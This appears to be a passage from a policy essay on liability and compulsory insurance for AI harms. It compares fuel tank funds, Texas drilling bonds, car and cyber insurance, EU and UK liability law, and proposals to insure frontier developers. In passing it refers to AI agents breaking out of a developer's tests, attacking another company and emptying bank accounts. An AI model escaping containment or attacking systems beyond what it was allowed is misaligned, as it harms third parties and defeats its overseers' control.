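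The main weakness is that only one state changed its system, so anything else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could have contributed to the result. The records also lack installation dates for 53% of tanks in Illinois and 64% in Indiana, which makes it harder to tell which stations were still operating. Private insurance also gave owners a new reason to hide leaks, since a leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt that many did so, because the federal penalty was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the soil before buying a station. They called for someone to repeat the study in the nine other states that had closed their funds to new claims by 2007.

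Owners in all three states were insured throughout, so the study compares flat prices with prices that track risk. Its result fits the earlier worked example and is a reason to doubt that the flat charges that fund much tanker and nuclear compensation improve safety much.

The state funds were also reluctant to enforce their own conditions. They could refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules, but a federal official told Yin and colleagues that administrators often paid anyway, because refusing would leave the pollution in the ground. Private insurers could avoid that dilemma by turning away substandard tanks before they leaked.

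*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) argues that insurance can influence fuel tank owners when fines and direct orders do not. A fine does little to deter a firm that would go bankrupt before paying it, and firms ignore orders that regulators fail to enforce. Indiana, for example, had six field inspectors in the 1990s and checked only 10% to 20% of its tanks each year. An insurer has to ask about a tank before it can price the policy. If every station needs cover to operate, an insurer with money at stake will have reviewed every station's paperwork, though not necessarily inspected the tank.

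### Texas requires bonds from oil drillers

The owner of an oil or gas well is supposed to plug (seal) it once it stops producing. An owner with few assets can sell the oil, go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with an "orphan" well. A 2001 Texas law required every driller to post a bond or similar security, under which an outside firm typically promises to pay if the driller does not. The price depended on the driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

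The rule took effect for each firm when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose their deadlines. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) could therefore compare firms that came up for renewal just before and just after the rule began, and compare bonded with unbonded firms in the same month.

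Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the bond requirement took effect, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the figure stayed at 7%. The requirement raised the overall exit rate by five to seven percentage points. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their output by about 5% as they became bonded. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

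Drillers who left after the change abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25% per lease. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig.

The evidence on firms leaving is stronger than the evidence on accidents. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual drillers, so the accident estimate compares Texas as a whole before and after June 2001, when the legislature passed the law. Using Louisiana as a comparison reduces the estimated fall to 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. The bond is still a plausible cause, because the other oil and gas rules that Texas changed in those years were mostly procedural, and because violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, as the judgment-proof argument predicts.

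The bonds were too small to make drillers bear the full cost of their damage. Under amounts Texas set in 1991, a driller with up to ten wells needed only $25,000 of security, according to McFarland in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. Plugging a single well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. The improvement therefore probably came more from screening, since firms with poor records or weak finances would have found a bond expensive or impossible to get.

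Small bonds do much less to cover clean-up costs than to prevent damage. Texas still had nearly 8,900 orphan wells in May 2025, more than two decades after the bond rule, and at least eight had burst with brine since the previous October, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* estimates that plugging and clean-up across the 15 states that produce nearly all American oil and gas would cost $151.3 billion if governments had to do the work, and that less than 2% of that has been set aside. In UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, Boomhower calls such financial requirements "an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries". The Texas results support that claim for prevention, but paying for the damage would take far larger bonds.

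### Passing the risk to firms that cannot pay

A company can also escape liability by letting a smaller firm do the dangerous work. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins examined whether small firms multiplied in industries that exposed workers to substances that cause disease years later. They estimated that attempts to avoid liability increased the number of small American corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. This evidence is indirect, because small firms may have multiplied in those industries for other reasons, and counting them does not show whether larger companies gave them the dangerous work.

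In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied oil wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas. About 8% change hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones tend to go to the weakest firms. According to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), wells that had stopped producing were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a sale than similarly idle wells that had not been sold. The gap was about nine points when a large firm sold to a small one.

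Some of these sales make economic sense, because a small firm with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. The researchers also could not assign wells to buyers at random, and owners may sell the wells that no owner would have plugged soon. But transferred wells produced about as much as the others, so higher production does not explain why fewer of them were plugged.

An insurance mandate for AI could prompt similar transfers if it applied only to the largest developers. A developer might license a risky model to a thinly funded company to run. To prevent this, a legislature could attach the insurance requirement to the model, so that anyone running it would need the same cover.

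### More car insurance, more deaths

Compulsory insurance can also increase accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998, when many states began to require car insurance. Cohen and Dehejia concluded that insuring more drivers increased traffic deaths. They also found about 6% more deaths where states adopted no-fault laws, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause.

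The study uses the timing of the insurance laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between drivers. Its estimate could be wrong if states passed these laws along with other changes that affected road deaths, or passed them because accidents were already rising. Still, the result fits what moral hazard theory predicts when an insurer cannot observe care. A car insurer in those decades knew a driver's age, address and past claims, but not how fast the driver went on a given night. By contrast, an underground tank's age and material stay on record, and the owner cannot change them from one day to the next.

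### Cyber insurers and the lawyers

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI in subject matter, and its record is discouraging. The market grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Victims began to sue, and companies wanted insurance for the legal bills. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market, hoping insurers would discover which defenses worked and reward customers for using them.

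*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurance largely failed to improve security. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security got little or no discount. Insurers relied on long questionnaires because a thorough technical inspection costs money and might drive the customer to a competitor. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts without it.

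Insurers also knew too little about past incidents. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods as defenses improved. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Cyber insurers can also reduce their losses by lowering legal costs after a breach. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation. Those lawyers sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were missing, because the victims could use that record in court. But without the record, the insurer cannot learn how to avoid the next breach.

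This account is based on the market's history, not on a comparison of breach rates at similar companies with and without cover. Some insurers do insist on particular controls, and their customers might have suffered more attacks without those controls. The evidence shows that insurers had weak tools and weak incentives to improve security, but not whether cyber insurance slightly reduced attacks, had no effect or made companies less careful.

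### When required cover reduced harm

The four kinds of cover differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | What sets the price | What the insurer can check | What it pays for | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tanks | Age, material, past leaks | Most of the hazard | Mainly clean-up required by law | About 2,000 to 3,200 fewer leaks in eight years |
| Oil wells | Finances and safety record | The driller's record | Plugging required by law | 65% fewer orphan wells per lease among departing firms |
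| Cars | Driver's profile and past claims | Little of the driving itself | Injury and damage claims | More deaths |
| Cyber | Mostly revenue and industry | Answers to a questionnaire | Lawsuits and the customer's own losses | No estimate |

Four cases are too few to show which difference matters most, but in both successes prices depended on risk and an outsider could examine the hazards or records. The firms that changed most, such as the small Texas drillers, also could not have paid for a serious accident on their own. A mandate should therefore have the least effect where the liable party can already pay for the harm, as a leading AI developer probably can for losses up to a few billion dollars.

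The kind of liability probably mattered too. A station owner has to report and clean up a leak whether or not anyone sues, so the insurer cannot avoid the main cost through litigation. It saves money chiefly by preventing leaks or finding them early. In a negligence case, an insurer can also save money by hiding evidence of carelessness. Strict liability for AI would weaken that motive, because victims would not need the evidence to win. Some of the motive would remain, since lawyers could still dispute whether the AI caused the loss, and a statute that lifted the liability limit for recklessness would make evidence of carelessness valuable again.

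Even strict liability requires someone to notice the harm and trace it to its source. Fuel in the soil under a gas station has an obvious origin. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that when a criminal uses AI to find a software flaw and write an attack, neither the victim nor its insurer may ever learn that AI was involved. The developer's insurer would then pay nothing and have no reason to ask for better safeguards.

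### How far tanks and wells resemble AI models

No simple measurement predicts failure in an AI model the way age or wall thickness does in a fuel tank. Testers can look for dangerous behavior but cannot yet reliably find every fault, and a clean result may only mean that they did not try the right prompt. Schwarcz and Wolff see little agreement on how to make AI safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing. A developer may also replace its model before an insurer has collected a year of claims, whereas a tank changes slowly over decades.

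The systems around a model are easier to inspect. An insurer can check who may copy the model, whether agents under test can reach the internet, and whether the developer keeps logs. In a 2025 IBM survey, 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls. Schwarcz and Wolff cite the survey to show how unprepared companies are, but it also suggests that insurers could start with a basic precaution that they can check. The figure does not prove that access controls would have stopped the breaches, because it does not show how many companies without a breach had them.

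The Hugging Face breach illustrates the limits of such inspections. An insurer visiting OpenAI beforehand could have confirmed that the company ran its hacking tests in a sealed environment, but it would probably have missed the flaw in the proxy. It could still have objected to switching off the models' guardrails while so much depended on that one barrier.

The Texas bonds are a partial answer, because their issuers judged the driller's record and finances as well as the hazard of its wells. An AI insurer could also look at how a developer had handled earlier incidents and whether it fixed the problems that testers reported. This works only if the insurer learns about the incidents, so Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report them. They see regulation as the better route to safety, but reporting would also make insurers more useful.

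Screening would have to work differently on frontier developers than on drillers. Much of the improvement in Michigan and Texas came from the worst stations and drillers closing, which consumers hardly noticed because so many others remained. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an insurer that refused to cover one would be shutting down a major company and would face heavy pressure to find a way to offer coverage. Refusal is a more practical threat against deployers, which are far more numerous, though many of them may be risky only because they all use the same model.

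When many companies rely on the same AI models, insurers also lose some of the statistical advantage they had with fuel tanks. Michigan's stations had well over a thousand leaks a year in the early 1990s, mostly unrelated to one another, so insurers could learn which tanks failed and spread the losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds that insurers already cover some types of AI risk and exclude others, and identifies dependence on a few underlying models as the clearest source of simultaneous losses. Insurers may learn to price frequent, contained accidents, such as an agent sending payments to the wrong account, much as they learned to price leaking tanks, but they will have far less data on rare catastrophes whose costs exceed what a developer could pay.

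## European rules for AI and automated vehicles: operator, producer or insurer first

European lawmakers have differed on whom the victims of an AI system should claim from first. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution with a draft law attached, chose the operator. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), starts with the producer. Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* sends victims of self-driving cars to the vehicle's insurer. All three let victims sue other parties as well, so none channels liability in the strict sense.

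| Law or proposal | First target of a claim | Compulsory cover | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament's draft regulation (2020) | Operators | Yes, for listed high-risk systems | The Commission never proposed it |
| AI Liability Directive (2022) | Whoever was at fault | No | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Product Liability Directive (2024) | Manufacturer | No | Covers products marketed from December 9, 2026 |
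| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act (2018) | The vehicle's insurer | Yes | In force since April 2021 |
| Automated Vehicles Act (2024) | The vehicle's insurer | Yes | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

### Parliament's two kinds of operator

The European Parliament adopted its resolution in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It could not pass the draft law itself, because in the EU only the Commission can normally propose legislation.

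Parliament compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car, since both control something that puts strangers at risk. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with anyone involved and may not have known the robot was there. The operator will often be the first party the pedestrian can find. Parliament thought existing law was mostly adequate for claims against producers and hackers, the other likely defendants.

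The draft used "operator" in an unusually broad sense. A frontend operator was anyone who benefited from using the system and had some control over its risks, like the shop in the hacked bank accounts case. A backend operator continuously defined the technology's features and supplied data and essential support, which could describe the deployer or the developer. But a backend operator that also counted as the system's producer would have fallen under product liability law instead. The victims could therefore have had to sue the shop and the deployer under one law and the developer under another.

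Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable. They could not have escaped liability by arguing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Their only general defense would have been force majeure, an extraordinary event outside their control. The rule would have applied only to systems on an official list, which Parliament left blank and the Commission was to review at least every six months.

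For every other system, the draft presumed that the operator was at fault. To escape liability, the operator would usually have had to prove that it chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed all updates. If a hacker had tampered with the system and could not be found or could not pay, the operator would have had to compensate the victim.

If a system had several operators, each would have been liable to the victim for the full amount, and they would then have divided the cost according to how much control each had. For example, a frontend operator with 20% of the control that paid a victim €500,000 could have reclaimed €400,000 from the backend operator, but would have borne the whole loss if the backend operator was bankrupt.

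Both kinds of operator would have needed insurance for high-risk systems, but only up to low liability limits. An operator would have owed at most €2 million for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system, and €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses. If a robot injured ten people whose losses came to €5 million, each would receive 40% of their loss. Parliament justified these limits by assuming that one operation would usually harm one person. That assumption is reasonable for a cleaning robot, but less so for an AI agent, which can empty thousands of bank accounts in a single run.

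The low limits would have made the insurance easier to sell. Parliament worried that insurers had too little data to price AI risks, and that operators left to the market would buy the cheapest policy. It opposed a publicly funded EU compensation fund, but encouraged member states to set up temporary funds for accidents whose damages far exceeded the limits.

### Why the Commission chose fault instead

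In September 2022 the Commission proposed a directive updating product liability rules and an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive was much weaker than Parliament's draft. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Victims would generally still have had to prove the fault.

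The Commission described this as a first stage. Five years after the deadline for adopting the directive into national law, it would consider whether some operators should face strict liability and compulsory insurance. In its public consultation, consumer groups and academics had supported both, while most responding businesses called strict liability disproportionate. The Commission was also concerned about the effect on companies adopting AI, especially small ones. Parliament had shared that concern but had proposed low limits on liability to address it.

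In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw even the weaker proposal, the directive, because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* also points to calls for simpler digital regulation. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had held a hearing on the proposal less than two weeks before the announcement and planned to keep working on it into 2026. In December 2025 the committee rejected a proposal to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

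The AI agent break-ins of 2026 reopened the argument over AI liability. In an October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed national governments for the directive's failure (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Socialist members called for the directive's return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, was already a full rulebook.

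The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it does not generally give victims a right to compensation. Soares reports this objection from Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the act. For now, people harmed by AI in the EU must therefore rely on national fault rules or the new product liability law.

### Software becomes a product

The EU has made producers strictly liable for defective products since 1985, but lawyers long disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity.

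Victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must also consider an AI system's ability to learn or acquire new features after its release. Under Parliament's draft, victims of listed systems would have had to show only that the system's activity had harmed them.

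The directive lets victims choose among several defendants:

- the company that made the finished product, or that put its own name on it
- the maker of a defective component, including software
- anyone who substantially modified the product and then supplied it
- the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU
- in some cases, warehousing firms, distributors and online platforms

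If a deployer sold an AI agent under its own brand and a defect in the underlying model injured someone, the victim could sue the deployer as the manufacturer and the developer as the maker of the component. A business that only used the agent would not be among the parties liable under these rules. As in Parliament's draft, companies that are liable for the same damage can each owe the full amount. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a hacker contributed to the damage, though it can pursue the hacker afterwards.

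Contracts cannot limit a victim's claim, but they still affect who ultimately bears the loss. The directive explicitly allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to waive, by contract, its right of recourse against that company. The directive does not require anyone to carry insurance. It also abolishes member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for injuries caused by identical products, so all of a producer's assets are now at risk, though they may not cover the damages.

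The directive does not apply to nuclear accidents that international conventions cover. EU law therefore lets victims sue the maker of a faulty component in most industries but does not override nuclear channeling.

### How the directive makes defects easier to prove

A victim with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once the victim has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if it is the kind of damage such a defect typically causes.

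The presumption most useful against AI companies applies when the technology is so complex that the victim would find it excessively difficult to prove the case, even after disclosure. The victim then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, as a developer might with logs showing that its model worked properly and that someone had changed the deployer's instructions. Good records could therefore help an honest company, whereas some cyber insurers' lawyers have had reason to avoid creating them.

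Developers can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under their control. This includes knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defense could help a developer whose model failed in a way that no known test could reveal. Member states may exclude it in some circumstances. Finland excludes it, while Germany, the Netherlands and most other countries whose bills the law firm Covington (2025) tracked have kept it.

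A company that can still update its software after the sale keeps control of it, and may be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Frontier developers normally run their models on their own servers, so they would find it hard to argue that a product had left their control.

### Stolen money and damaged businesses

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used professionally. Only natural persons can claim. They can recover financial losses that result from covered harm, such as wages lost after an injury, but not purely financial losses.

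These exclusions leave out the kinds of AI accident that have caused the most concern in 2026. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. The victims in the hacked bank accounts case are natural persons, but their main loss is money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money.

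The directive may not cover a model that is still being tested internally. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service in the EU, and an agent that escapes from an American laboratory may be neither. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy nonprofit, says that recent incidents have exposed gaps in protection for European businesses as well as individuals. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive could have helped these businesses somewhat, because it would have made it easier for companies to bring claims and covered any loss that national law recognizes.

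### Late national laws

Member states must have national laws implementing the directive in place by December 9, 2026, and victims will bring their claims under those laws. A summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

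When a government is late in writing an EU directive into national law, victims are in a weak position, because private parties generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. An Austrian injured by defective software might have to sue under the old law and ask the court to interpret it in line with the new directive. If that failed, the victim might be able to claim compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

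The new rules also do not apply to older products. The original text covered products marketed after December 9, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date a day earlier to match the deadline. An AI model released in November 2026 remains under the 1985 directive unless its maker later changes it substantially. Developers update their models so often that courts will probably have to decide which updates create a new product.

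### The British insurer pays first

Britain's 2018 Act deals with a narrower problem. Drivers must already carry insurance for the injuries they cause, but an accident victim normally has to show that the driver was careless. A car that drives itself may have no careless driver. Section 2 of the Act makes the insurer liable when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road.

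Suppose such a car brakes too late and injures a cyclist, causing £400,000 in losses. The cyclist was riding without lights, and a court attributes 25% of the damage to that, so the insurer owes the cyclist £300,000. The cyclist does not have to identify the software supplier or prove that the car was defective, and can recover even if nobody was negligent. The person behind the wheel can also claim for injuries, unless the accident was entirely due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

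The insurer then has a statutory right to recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* explains. Who ultimately bears the loss depends on what the insurer can prove about the collision.

| What the insurer can prove | Who finally bears the £300,000 |
|---|---|
| The car's driving system was defective | The carmaker, which may have a contract claim against its software supplier |
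| A garage had carelessly misaligned a sensor | The garage |
| The owner had knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update | The owner, if the policy excludes such accidents |
| Nothing that makes anyone else liable | The insurer and, through premiums, its customers |

The Act still allows the cyclist to sue the carmaker, but the cyclist has little reason to. The insurer-first rule therefore gives victims much of what channeling does without giving any company immunity. It also avoids the tanker conventions' low limits on injury claims, because British motor insurance has no upper limit for injuries, though insurers can limit their liability for property damage.

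The carmaker's incentive to improve the software depends on whether insurers pursue recourse. Suppose proving a defect would cost an insurer £150,000 that it could not recover, and it had a 40% chance of winning. A claim for £300,000 would be worth £120,000 on average, so the insurer would drop it. If the same fault had caused 20 such accidents and the same evidence served for all of them, the claims would be worth £2.4 million in total. Insurers see many accidents, so they can find and prove patterns that a single victim would miss. They can also charge more to insure a dangerous model, which makes the car harder to sell.

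The insurer's right of recourse does not clarify the underlying law. An insurer suing a carmaker must rely on ordinary negligence law or Britain's 1987 product liability law, which does not clearly treat software on its own as a product. A car is clearly a product, so the carmaker is easier to sue than its software supplier. Britain has left the EU, so it need not adopt the new directive's presumptions.

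If the law exempts a vehicle from insurance, as it does for some public bodies' vehicles, the owner is liable instead of the insurer. The Act does not provide for other uninsured vehicles, but Britain's existing scheme for victims of uninsured drivers may cover the harm they cause.

### A company that answers for the driving

Sections 1 and 2 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* took effect on April 21, 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The list was still empty in 2025, so the sections had produced no record of how quickly insurers paid victims or how often they recovered the money.

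The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 replaces the list with a system of authorization. The Law Commission, the government's adviser on law reform, had recommended applying the insurer's liability to any vehicle authorized as self-driving, according to Browne Jacobson's *Automated vehicle insurance and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Each authorized vehicle will need an "authorized self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or the software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. This company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and keep the vehicle safe after authorization. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorization, and giving them false safety information is a crime.

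Under the new Act, the cyclist in the example would still claim first from the insurer rather than the self-driving entity, and the insurer would still need a legal ground to recover the money from the entity. The Act makes the company that controls the software responsible for safety, while an insurer with a local office and available funds deals with the victim.

An AI agent would be harder to fit into this system. A crash victim can use a car's number plate to find its insurer, but a bank customer whose savings disappear may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was. An insurer-first law for AI would need a way to trace an agent to an insurance policy, and would have to cover financial losses that motor insurance was not designed to pay.

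### Bertolini's single operator

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, argues that Europe should go further and establish a single point of claim. It recommends strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with one responsible operator. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* reports that the study concludes neither the new Product Liability Directive nor the AI Liability Directive adequately covers the risks of these systems. MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports that Bertolini considered the original AI Liability Directive worse than no legislation.

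That judgment is plausible because the directive would have added new rules of evidence to 27 national systems, each with its own idea of fault. Victims would have faced more legal argument without gaining a uniform right to compensation. Making a single operator strictly liable would spare them that argument, whereas Parliament's 2020 draft could have left them facing two operators and a producer.

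The main difficulty is choosing the operator. In an earlier study for the same committee, Bertolini favored placing liability on the party best able to identify a risk, control it and manage its cost. But a hospital may choose how doctors use a diagnostic system's results, while the developer controls the model's accuracy. Naming the hospital as operator gives patients an obvious defendant but leaves the developer less exposed to liability. Naming the developer increases its exposure, but gives patients a less obvious defendant and may make the developer pay for a hospital's poor supervision.

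Recourse could correct a bad choice of who is liable first, but only if the law restricted contract terms that cap a developer's liability at a year's fees. Parliament's resolution had asked the Commission to consider rules against such terms. The law would also have to require insurance or a solvency test, to stop companies from giving the operator's role to a subsidiary with few assets.

The focus on high-risk systems creates a different gap. The AI Act applies that category mainly to particular applications, such as hiring, credit scoring and safety equipment, and regulates general-purpose models separately. An agent that broke out of a developer's test and attacked another company might not count as high-risk, even if it caused more damage than many listed systems.

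Opponents of new liability rules, such as Kokalari, say that further regulation would put European developers at a greater disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. The burden might be more even than they suggest, because a liability law can apply to any company whose system causes harm in Europe, as Parliament's 2020 draft would have done. Foreign developers could still withhold products, and a small European operator might find insurance harder to buy than a large American one would. Courts have yet to apply the Product Liability Directive's presumptions, so legislators also have a reasonable case for waiting to see how they do. But waiting will teach legislators little about claims for purely financial losses or harm to businesses, which the directive doesn't cover.

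## Proposals to make frontier developers the single insured party

Several American writers want the law to treat the developer of a frontier AI model much as nuclear law treats the operator of a power plant. They disagree about how much the developer should owe, who should insure it, and who should pay when the damage exceeds the policy's limit.

Some proponents have a financial interest in these proposals because a mandate could bring their employer business. Cristian Trout, who has written the most detailed plans, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer of AI agents. So do Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, Trout's co-authors on a 2026 proposal. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout states that the research behind the main plan was finished before the job began and that the company did not pay for it.

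### A nuclear-style law for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal is the only one of these built on channeling in the strict sense. It would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute might define such events by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful. It could still argue that a claimant had caused the harm or failed to limit it.

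Victims and developers would dispute the definition because it decides which body of law applies. The $20 million in losses in the hacked bank accounts case was not a catastrophe, but victims could argue that the same agent might easily have emptied a million accounts. If a court accepted that argument, they would have one defendant and would not need to prove carelessness. Otherwise, they would have three defendants and ordinary accident law would apply. Nuclear law has a similar threshold for waiving operators' defenses, and the Three Mile Island accident did not meet it.

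Trout chooses the developer because economic studies generally find that the developer can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Users can do less to prevent it as models become more independent and as developers come to know far more about the models than users do.

Trout would cap the developer's liability well above what the developer could pay. Trout does not propose a figure, but suggests that raising the cap much beyond $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. Without a cap, premiums could become unaffordable. Trout also thinks AI's benefits to the public justify keeping premiums down.

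A limit that high would barely reduce what victims collect, since the developer would run out of money before reaching it, but it would not help them much either. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets and a $2 billion policy caused $50 billion in damage. Victims would collect at most $7 billion, or 14% of their losses, unless the government paid more. Trout expects government reinsurance or a similar scheme to cover losses that private insurers cannot.

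Compulsory insurance in this plan covers what developers cannot pay. It also makes every developer pay for the risk now, through an annual premium, even if its managers do not believe in the risk. Without premiums, the market may reward the least cautious developer, because when several companies estimate an uncertain danger, the one that underestimates it most is likely to move fastest.

### Two billion dollars of cover and no captives

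Trout's 2025 article works out the insurance mandate in more detail by comparing a version that Trout expects to fail with a better one.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| What the policy covers | Many kinds of harm, including small accidents | Named catastrophic risks |
| Required cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
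| Catastrophe exclusions | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Captives | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurer's credit rating | No minimum | High, such as an A from AM Best |

Under the broad mandate, several large insurers would probably compete for customers. They might set prices too low to win market share and collect data, then wait to see what claims came in. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives (insurers they own), which would give no outsider a reason to question their judgment.

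The narrow mandate concentrates the risk in a few very large policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on one client would also have to model how an accident might happen before any claims came in.

This cover would be expensive. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit a year for up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, compared with the 0.05% to 0.5% that cyber policies typically cost. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout doubts that insurers would sell one voluntarily, and expects the market to fail somewhere above $500 million.

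Most of that price would reflect uncertainty. In the earlier example, a $20 billion accident had a 0.10% chance of happening each year, so expected annual claims on a $2 billion policy would be only $2 million. Insurers would be charging 60 to 100 times as much, either because they think the risk is far greater than the example assumes or because they want a large extra charge for bearing the uncertainty.

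Two billion dollars is also a small policy for an accident of that size. Even if premiums matched risk perfectly and the developer's own $5 billion were also at stake, the monitoring system in the example would cost the developer $10 million a year and save it $5.6 million. For the developer to adopt it, the insurer would have to make monitoring a condition of cover, or the law would have to require about $7.5 billion of insurance. Trout gives $2 billion as a minimum, so a legislature could require more if someone would sell the policy.

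A leading developer could probably pay a $2 billion claim without insurance, so the usual argument about judgment-proof firms does little to justify a mandate of this size. Trout relies more on other reasons why developers might take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be optimists, and each company bears the full cost of safety research that its rivals can copy. An outside insurer could counteract all three, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the effect of bonds on small Texas drillers.

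### When insurers prefer lawyers to engineers

An insurer can save money by helping its clients avoid liability instead of preventing harm, as happened in the cyber insurance market. Strict liability weakens that incentive, so Trout wants clear and strict liability rules to accompany any mandate.

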